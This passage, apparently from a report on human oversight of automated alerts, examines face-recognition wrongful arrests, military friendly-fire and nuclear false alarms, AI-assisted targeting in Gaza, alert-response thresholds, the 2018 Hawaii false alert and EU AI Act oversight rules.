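Most police rules on face recognition include some version of the caveat that a match is only a lead. A 2017 US Justice Department template said that a result was "an investigative lead only" and did not establish probable cause without further investigation. A 2019 guide from a police chiefs' association and a technology institute called it "a strong clue, and nothing more". Jacksonville Beach had a similar written policy before Dillon's arrest.

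Police leaders say the rule is sound and officers broke it. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended complaint did not. The sheriff's office told Hipos and Yu that its training was "unequivocally clear", that results "are never 'matches'", and that the officer was wrong to find probable cause "solely" from a face search. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out anyone who brought him a face match as probable cause.

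The ACLU argues that an officer can follow the rule and still arrest the wrong person. Jacksonville Beach's policy told officers to rely on the department's "own identity determination" and not solely on the program. It did not explain what this involved or mention the problem with line-ups, so an officer could reasonably think that a line-up satisfied the policy.

The record supports the ACLU on this point. O'Connell did not rely solely on the face search, because he also had a witness who said she was certain. The Pinellas office's criticism is correct only if the line-up added no independent evidence, as the ACLU argues. If even the agency that runs the database needs that argument to explain what O'Connell did wrong, the rule should include it.

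The police have a stronger argument about the warrant application. If O'Connell left out the plate search or Dillon's denial, no caveat made him do so, and a better policy on face recognition might not have prevented it. The complaint also alleges that no supervisor reviewed the application, which a department could fix without changing its rules on the technology.

According to the ACLU's complaint, in March 2026 Sheriff Waters's officers arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft, after an "85% match" and a line-up with the victim. Richardson had been at work 400 miles away. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that he spent more than 50 days in jail; according to the complaint, it was nearly three months. If that account is right, Waters could not get his own officers to treat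 a match as only a lead, even though he publicly insisted on that caveat.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, gave the caveat some legal force by letting Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face match to arrest him for cheque fraud. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue. It also doesn't settle the harder question of what counts as corroboration, which Dillon's case raises because his warrant did include something that looked like it.

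### What Detroit changed

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and accepted much stricter rules. Its police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a line-up. Before they put someone found through a face search in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime, such as a phone record that places them nearby. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get a warrant.

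The rule on line-ups matters most because it puts independent evidence before the line-up. A detective who has already heard a witness say "100%" will find it hard to take seriously a plate search that found nothing. Under Detroit's rules, O'Connell would have had to look for a link between Dillon and Jacksonville Beach before asking for a line-up. He had only the match when he asked for one, so the case against Dillon should have stopped there.

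Detroit's police have run fewer face searches since the settlement. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but the drop doesn't show that each remaining search is safer. Detectives may have stopped making only weak requests, or useful ones as well. Crime in Detroit fell over the same period, which would reduce searches under any rules.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the rules prevent errors. The Dillon complaint lists three wrongful arrests in Detroit between July 2019 and February 2023, and none after that. At the earlier pace, a two-year gap would happen by chance about one time in five, and some cases take years to become public. There is also no good evidence on how many cases go unsolved because of the rules. To find out, Detroit would have to track the leads its detectives dropped for lack of other evidence, and learn later how many of the people identified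 were guilty.

Indiana also bars arrests that rest only on a match and a line-up, according to the ACLU, and at least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using the technology. ID Tech reports that New Jersey lawmakers are considering limits on face matches in warrant applications. A ban prevents all wrongful arrests of this kind, but police also lose the correct leads.

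Those leads can matter. New York's police department reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019, which produced 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases. These figures show how often detectives got a name to work with, but not how often it was the right one. The department said at the time that it knew of no false arrest in the city from a face match, but the Dillon complaint lists one from April 2025.

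Dillon's case shows why detectives want the technology. O'Connell had already searched booking photographs and the county's sex-offender register and found nobody. He could also have asked McDonald's for account or payment records, since the man in the footage seems to have ordered on his phone, but the lawyers believe police never did. A false match can also lead police to stop looking for the real culprit.

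### What to tell the judge

In the Kentucky case, Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. For a face match, a full picture starts with the quality of the photograph, the program's name, the number of candidates and the suspect's rank among them. The warrant application should call the suspect a candidate, not a match, and explain that any score it gives measures resemblance.

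It should also separate the evidence that came from the match from the evidence that did not. A line-up belongs in the first group, as does a detective's own comparison of the faces. The application then needs to include whatever points the other way, including checks that found nothing. Here is how an honest application might have described the evidence against Dillon, if the complaint is accurate:

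A face-recognition program listed Robert Dillon among [number] people who resemble the man in the footage. The search used phone photographs of a screen, in which the man's face is shadowed and turned away. Police put Dillon's photograph in a line-up because of this result. The restaurant's manager picked it and said she was certain, but a witness might well pick an innocent person who looked like the culprit. She also said the man was a regular customer. Dillon lives more than 300 miles away, denies ever visiting Jacksonville Beach and reports a scar from his hairline to his nose. Plate readers in the county did not record either of his vehicles that day, the day before or the day after. Police have no evidence independent of the face search that connects him to the restaurant.

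A judge would have little reason to sign this, and writing the last sentence might have stopped O'Connell from asking. He had everything he needed to write it except the number in brackets, which only the sheriff's office could have supplied. The office that runs a search should therefore send every result with a form that gives the number of candidates and its view of the picture's quality, and the detective should have to attach that form to the application.

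## Passing warnings up and down a military command

An air-defence crew may have one minute to decide whether the object on its radar is a missile, while a detective can leave a face match in a file for six months before asking for a warrant. If the crew fires at a friendly aircraft, a correction comes too late for the pilot.

A captain or general can't watch every screen and so acts on short spoken reports from subordinates. Secrecy limits who can check a warning at the time and who can learn from it later. For example, the US government published only a summary of its main study of the Patriot missile system's 2003 mistakes. But warships and warning centres record much of their data, so investigators can sometimes compare what the instruments showed with what people reported.

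### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters like Patriot's own.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes, including the criteria the software used to classify objects by their flight path. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending towards an airfield could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

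The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query by radio and got no reply. A friendly aircraft should answer this query automatically with a code. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado did not reply because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The pilot and navigator therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. The Patriot unit also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used.

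A missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy anyway. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board also counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot units engaged. If friendly aircraft failed to answer on 5% of flights (an invented figure) and missiles never answered, there would be 200 silent friendly flights for each missile. The rest of the evidence had to come from the flight path, and the criteria for judging it were loose.

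Nobody was well placed to correct the crew. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through another unit's radio and could not see what was happening in the wider airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

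US Central Command also blamed the IFF failure and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This fits the British inquiry's findings, since the crew had followed the rules and the inquiry listed those rules among the causes.

In the same war, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names Lieutenant Nathan White among the dead. Patriot units fired at these two friendly aircraft and at nine enemy ballistic missiles, so by the board's figures about one target in five or six was friendly. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so the error rate looks very low when measured per flight.

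The board did not consider automation a mistake. Patriot units destroyed at least eight of the nine missiles, and none caused any damage. A largely automatic procedure makes sense against a heavy missile attack, which might overwhelm a crew that stopped to check every object. But Iraq fired few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

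### The Army's habits and the Navy's

The US Navy has a similar system called Aegis. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services use their systems. Both systems have settings that range from manual identification of each aircraft to firing automatically unless a person intervenes, so the services' rules and training strongly affect how much crews rely on the software.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said crews practised rote drills instead of judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was set to require a person's approval before firing, and the operator gave it. Like the students in the flight simulator experiments, these operators had other grounds for doubt, but much less time to look for them.

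The Navy has several sailors identify each aircraft, even when the software could do it. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning, a warning that the Patriot crew also needed. However, the manual also told sailors who were short of time and had received no correct reply to assume that the aircraft was an enemy, so they would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile.

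The comparison can't show which approach causes fewer mistakes. Ships and land units face different traffic, and each system has had only a few disasters. The manual appeared three years after the Navy's worst disaster, so it is poor evidence of what the crew involved had learned.

### Right instruments and wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had heard that a fighter was diving at his ship. But according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and sending the code the control tower had given it.

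The error began soon after the airliner took off, when an operator briefly detected a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The code never appeared again. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport, which served both civilian and military flights. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

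Twenty to thirty seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the report as fact without checking the same figures on the console in front of him. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. Three others supported the report, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

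Captain Rogers was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats and kept his display on the boats. The large screens he used could not show altitude. He held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because he wanted corroboration, and the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an attacker. He knew about the aircraft for roughly four minutes but had less than one for the final decision, which he made when it was about nine miles away.

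Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested that stress and expectation had distorted what the petty officer perceived. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and he had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14.

Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude had been decisive. He pointed out that without the F-14 label the ship would still have classed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and treated it the same way. If Crowe was right, the crew's starting assumption had removed much of the doubt before anyone misread a screen. Both men were judging officers of their own armed forces, though, and Crowe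 held Iran mainly responsible.

Another US warship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away. Its crew judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. That makes it harder to blame the whole error on an ambiguous radar picture.

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe noted. Its data fitted an airliner, but a person had to draw that conclusion. Kahn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what the system did when they write that it identified the plane as civilian.

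The ship then sent its headquarters a report that contradicted the ship's own recordings, and Crowe at first told the public, wrongly, that the plane had been diving and outside its usual corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports. The Navy disciplined nobody, but Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that arrives just before firing, and that the large screen show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

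### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Staff at US warning centres stopped false alarms with far higher stakes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes a system with two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and ground radars that detect the missile itself. Few faults could cause a false reading in both. Most of the data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, which sent its analysis to the bomber headquarters in Nebraska and two Pentagon command posts.

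On 9 November 1979, test data designed to look like a huge Soviet attack got into NORAD's live system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that operators saw the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack, so common sense alone could not have exposed the error. The military launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Eight minutes after the data appeared, NORAD concluded that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

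*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes the usual account of what ended the alarm, which comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from waking Carter when his military assistant phoned to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the one-minute figure is less certain than NORAD's eight minutes.

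Real missiles caused the next serious alarm, in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise included a launch whose possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive records that senior staff ended their emergency call after five minutes, once they worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, and a few more minutes of tracking showed where the missiles were going.

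The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly tested the lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s. The screen at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Staff there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch.

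In the best documented of these cases, staff at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed from post to post. Hart and Goldwater learned this months later by interviewing Air Force personnel, and the engineers' diagnosis of the chip fits what the staff described.

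Bomber crews had started their engines in the meantime. The senators thought this prudent because it protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. But a command plane in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Its crew were still responding to the alert when the correction came.

Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and gave its staff their first display of what they were sending out. The bomber headquarters told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data straight from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

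### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

In interviews years later, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the 1983 missile alert as a false alarm. He did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said that he had been far from certain. The usual explanation for the alert is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of missiles.

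The evidence is weaker than for the American cases. A former Soviet commander, Yuri Votintsev, confirmed that the incident happened, but most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself. The evidence doesn't show that he alone prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. His reasoning about the five missiles was also fallible. It would have given him no reason to doubt the 1979 test data, and an enemy who knew he reasoned this way could have begun with a small attack.

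### Why some warnings stopped

| Warning | Time available or taken | Evidence against it | Did the person judging it use that evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under a minute for the final decision | Altitude readings on several consoles | No, the captain's adviser did not look |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | The wider air picture | No, the crew had only a poor link to headquarters |
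| NORAD, November 1979 | Eight minutes | No launches on other warning systems | Yes |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A few minutes | Silent sensors and conflicting displays | Yes |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | Silent radars and an implausibly small attack | Yes, by his account |

In the cases that ended well, someone had a few minutes to compare the warning with independent evidence, and did so. The crew of the Vincennes had such evidence available, but that was not enough.

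NORAD's missile warnings also had to pass through more people than the Patriot crew's did before anyone could fire. NORAD judged whether an attack was happening, and others would have decided how to respond. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping those jobs separate. The Patriot crew had to do both in the same minute, while believing that the missile was heading toward them.

This explanation is plausible, but the pattern may look stronger than it is because these cases came to light through inquiries into deaths. If a Patriot crew waited 20 seconds and saw the missile symbol change to an aircraft symbol, there might be no report. The published summaries do not count such cases, so nobody outside the military can work out how often crews with poor information still made the right decision.

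The NORAD records are more complete. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about events such as heat sources that resembled launches. They held another 147, about two a week, on possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater list only four that went to the next level, which brought in senior officers, and none that reached the final level, which would have included the president. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that staff contained that alarm at a lower level.

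These counts are good evidence that staff routinely sorted out doubtful warnings rather than getting lucky a few times, but much weaker evidence that the system was safe. Four serious alarms without a disaster are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 50% per alarm. The real rate was surely far lower, but four alarms are too few to prove it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thought the same alarms could have turned out worse during a crisis or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

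Because none of these warnings was of a real attack, an officer who dismissed every one would also have had a perfect record. Hart and Goldwater worried about this and asked whether staff busy tracing false data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. The June alarms provide no evidence on that question because no real attack followed them.

### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Air-defence crews have little time because missiles are fast. Officers who approve strikes on named people can have hours to check the evidence, but not if software supplies names faster than they can review them.

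In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described such a program, called Lavender, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. They said the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

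If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that the target was a man would have caught very few of these errors. The figure also depends on who counted as a militant, and one source said the data used to train the program had included civil-defence workers.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

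An officer from Israel's signals-intelligence unit outlined some of the disputed method in a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, which *The Guardian* reported on in 2024. He described a tool that started from known members of a group, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those members, and applied a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions. The talk is evidence that the army had used such a tool, but it doesn't confirm the 37,000 names, the 90% or the 20 seconds. Those figures rest on anonymous testimony to one journalist, though the sources had direct experience and some described their own part in the strikes.

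In December 2024 *The Washington Post* cited people familiar with the work who said that the Israeli army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the paper that some troops used none. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that an Israeli intelligence officer had found people flagged because of a spreadsheet titled "finals". He caught the mistake when he opened the file and saw that it listed students taking exams. These accounts are also anonymous, and the army says that officers review AI-assisted targets independently.

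None of this shows whether the officer who approved a strike saw the person's rating. That matters because Abraham's sources said the cut-off changed during the war, so an officer who received only a name could not tell whether that person would have been on the list a week earlier.

Better training for that officer would not put the rating on the screen. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once the military starts using a system, and calls for certification before a contract is awarded. The older cases support part of that argument, since no operator in 2003 could have narrowed Patriot's criteria in the minute available. But the Vincennes crew's screens showed the correct altitude, so a certifier who checked only the displays would have missed the problem. Certification would also have to test the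 people who read the screens aloud to the captain.

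## Deciding what may be done on an alert, and testing the chain

Even if the captain of the Vincennes had received a correct report of the aircraft's altitude, he would have had to decide how sure he needed to be before firing. An organisation can decide in advance how sure it needs to be for each response it might make to an alert.

The calculation is the one a nurse faces when deciding whether to answer an alarm. If B is the benefit of acting on a true alert and C the harm of acting on a false one, acting beats doing nothing when p, the chance that the alert is true, is high enough:

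p > C ÷ (B + C)

The nurse has only one response to weigh, though, while a school has several, each with its own B and C.

### Two thresholds for one gun alert

Suppose the invented school district thinks finding a gun is worth 50 wasted trips down a corridor. Then B is 50 and C is 1, and the district should send someone to look whenever the chance of a gun is above one in 51, or about 2%.

Drawing guns is a further step beyond going and looking, so its B and C cover only the benefit and harm it adds. A drawn weapon gives an officer some extra protection if there is a gun, but if there isn't, the officer has needlessly pointed a pistol at a child. If the district counts the added benefit as twice the added harm, B is 2 and C is 1, and officers should draw their guns only when the chance of a gun is above 33%.

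The table shows how both thresholds apply to the three chances calculated earlier from the base rate and the software's and reviewer's error rates.

| Alert | Chance of a gun | Send someone to look? | Draw guns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 9% | Yes | No |
| Reviewer passed it | 47% | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer rejected it | 0.5% | No | No |

The 9% alert is far too weak to justify pointing a gun at anyone, but more than strong enough to justify sending somebody down the corridor to check. A person who hears "gun detected" will tend to point a gun when they shouldn't, while a person who has learned to ignore the software won't send anyone to check.

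All these weights are assumptions, and a real district would have to choose its own. The ratio of B to C is the largest number of false alerts the district would act on for each true alert. Setting B at 2 for drawn guns means accepting that officers may point them at two unarmed pupils for each armed one. Some school boards would never say they accept this, but their policies have the same effect.

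The answer on drawn guns is sensitive to the assumptions. If B is 1, the threshold rises to 50% and the 47% alert falls short. The alert also falls short with B at 2 if the same pictures tend to fool both the software and the reviewer, because the chance of a gun may then be only 15%. Sending someone to look is still right in both cases.

In a district where a gun turns up once every 1,000 days, only about one in 1,100 alerts that pass review is true. That is far below the 2% threshold when B is 50, so the district should send nobody. Most parents would reject that, and they can do so consistently if they think finding a gun is worth more than 1,100 wasted trips. The district could also find an easier way to look. If a teacher already in the corridor can glance round with a tenth of the trouble, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and even the 0.5% alert is worth a glance.

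Every policy on alerts contains weights like these, so the people who choose them should write them down and publish them. Those people are seldom the ones who would have a gun drawn on them. New York's gunshot contract in effect set C below zero, because false alerts raised the company's score. The Melbourne committee did much better by voting on how many extra falls it would accept.

### A ladder of responses

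The district can turn its thresholds into a graded list of responses, so that nobody has to do arithmetic during an alert. Each response depends on the evidence people have at that moment.

| Evidence | Response | Cost if there is no gun |
|---|---|---|
| A software alert | The operator opens a second camera, and the nearest adult looks from a safe distance | A few minutes |
| A reviewer has passed the picture | Police set out, knowing that the report comes from one camera, and staff keep pupils out of the corridor | A disrupted morning |
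| A witness has also seen a gun | The school locks down, and officers may draw their guns | Frightened pupils, some of them for a long time |
| An officer sees a gun and an immediate threat to life | The officer may shoot | Possibly a dead child |

An organisation should require independent corroboration before any irreversible action, such as shooting. A teacher who sees the boy's hands can provide it, but a second reviewer looking at the same frame can't, and neither can a witness choosing from a line-up that police built around a computer match.

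Independent evidence can greatly change the odds. Suppose a teacher would report a gun in 90% of cases where there is one and in 5% of cases where there isn't. If the teacher reports a gun after the reviewer has passed the alert, the chance that there is one rises from 47% to 94%. Requiring independent evidence also protects against a mistake in the 47% itself, since whatever fooled the software and the reviewer in a blurred frame is unlikely to fool someone standing ten metres away.

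The ladder is stricter than the earlier table, which let officers draw their guns at 47%. That table compared drawing a gun with never drawing it. An officer can usually look first and draw a few seconds later, so the better comparison is between acting now and acting after a check. Let D be the part of the benefit that the delay would lose if the alert is true. If the check always gives the right answer, acting at once is better only when:

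p > C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose an officer who first took a quick look at the boy's hands would lose a tenth of the benefit of drawing early. D is then 0.2, and the threshold rises from 33% to 83%. An officer with only a reviewed alert should look first, but one who also has the teacher's report doesn't need to.

### When delay costs lives

Police officers and air-defence crews can fairly object that people die while someone waits for corroboration. In the formula, this means D is large. If checking would lose the whole benefit, D equals B and the threshold drops back to 33%.

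The ladder avoids much of the delay because the mild responses start immediately. US bomber crews started their engines during the false alarm of June 1980 while staff were still comparing the warning with the sensors. Police can drive towards a school while an operator checks a second camera. In a real shooting, corroboration tends to arrive quickly because people hear the shots and report them.

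A rule requiring corroboration will still sometimes lead to a death, because a Patriot crew that waits for a second source may be killed if the missile is real. An organisation could allow an exception when waiting would lose nearly all the benefit of acting, if it writes the exception in advance and reviews every use. If crews use the exception often, they probably need a faster second source, such as the link to headquarters that the Patriot unit lacked in 2003. Loosening the rule would be cheaper, but it would leave crews just as poorly informed.

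### Taking an alert back

Any of these responses may already be under way when someone finds that the alert was false. At Kenwood, a cancellation went out within two minutes, but the principal missed it. In Hawaii in 2018, officials knew almost at once that an alert was false but took 38 minutes to correct it through the system that had sent it.

The alert came from a person, not a detector. On 13 January, the night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency surprised the day shift with a missile drill. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill". One officer, who reported hearing only "this is not a drill", chose the live template from a menu and clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt. Phones across the state showed this warning, reproduced in the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency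 Management Agency*: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

A lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, gave the commission a timeline of what happened next. The timeline, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), shows how long the public waited.

| Time | What the agency did | What the public learned |
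|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | Sent the alert | A missile was coming |
| 8:09–8:10 | Told the governor, the military and the Honolulu police that there was no missile | Nothing |
| 8:12 | Cancelled the alert in its software | Nothing |
| 8:20 | Posted on Facebook and Twitter | There was no threat, for those who saw the posts |
| 8:45 | Sent a correction to phones, radios and televisions | The alert was false |

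The 8:12 cancellation was only an instruction to other equipment to stop repeating the alert. It did not remove the warning from any phone or send an all-clear. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so staff met at 8:27 to discuss how to correct it. At 8:30 they phoned FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to agree on the type of message. They did not need FEMA's approval, according to an inspector general's report described by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The governor took longer to repeat the correction on Twitter because he did not know his password.

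The other officers who heard the recording understood that it was a drill, so asking any of them would probably have stopped the alert. Wiley criticised the lack of such a check, and the software's use of the same screen and the same "Are you sure?" prompt for tests and live alerts. The FCC could not judge at first whether the officer had believed the missile was real, because he refused an interview. Its final report accepted that he had, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The FCC recommended running tests in a closed environment and having more than one person confirm an alert, according to Connecticut Public (2018).

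Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and test, and has a correction ready to send. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) also announced a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds. Cancelling quickly helps only if the command also sends an all-clear.

A recall has to reach everyone who got the alert, through the same channel, and the sender needs to know who has read it. If 15 people receive a recall, as at Kenwood, and each independently has a 95% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them notice is only 46%. The sender should therefore ask for an acknowledgement and phone anyone who doesn't give one.

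Alerts could also expire unless someone renewed them. With a five-minute limit, the Kenwood principal's alert would have expired by 7:17, and the principal would have had to ask for its status. But a true alert could expire while the person responsible for it was busy, so the system should warn that person before it does.

People must also stop acting on an alert once someone cancels it. In June 1980, a US command plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A cancelled alert should not justify any action, including a "precautionary" search of the boy. But reviewers sometimes reject an alert about a real gun (about one in 190 rejections in the invented district), so officers must remain free to act on what they see for themselves. A cancellation message can cover both points: "Alert 212 cancelled at 10:44, second camera shows an umbrella, stop responding,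 report anything new."

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards law for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because pilots and radiologists who know about the bias still show it.

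For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition, the article also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police cases like Robert Dillon's, where the safeguard is needed, could therefore go without it. The article also doesn't require the two people to use new evidence, so if the program has found a very good lookalike, both may confirm the wrong person in good faith.

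Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs for remote biometric identification must record at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the names of the people who verified it. A defendant like Willie Lynch would benefit from this record. But the list leaves out the score, the threshold and the other candidates, and a log inside the software can't show what a detective later told a judge.

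None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and said the burden on companies had been heavier than expected. The regulation also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

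Systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a police force that starts using a face-search program in 2027 could run it for about three years before the rules apply.

### Whether human oversight works

Laws in many countries rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as fast becoming the default safeguard in US government use of AI. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and identified two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The second, which follows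 from the first, is that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the person who was meant to be watching.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a system, the agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and give evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

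In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators have caught automated errors in some studies. They argue that oversight can reduce risk if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own actions and attention, and intends to do the job. The officers sent to Kenwood had the power to approach Taki Allen differently but did not know about the cancellation. A reviewer in the last hour of a dull shift may have the power and the knowledge but be unable to concentrate.

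The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defend human oversight but accept that it is sometimes impossible, and that bad design can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They also want more than one layer of oversight, with someone who can stop a single output, someone who watches for patterns over weeks and can have the system retrained, and someone who enforces the rules.

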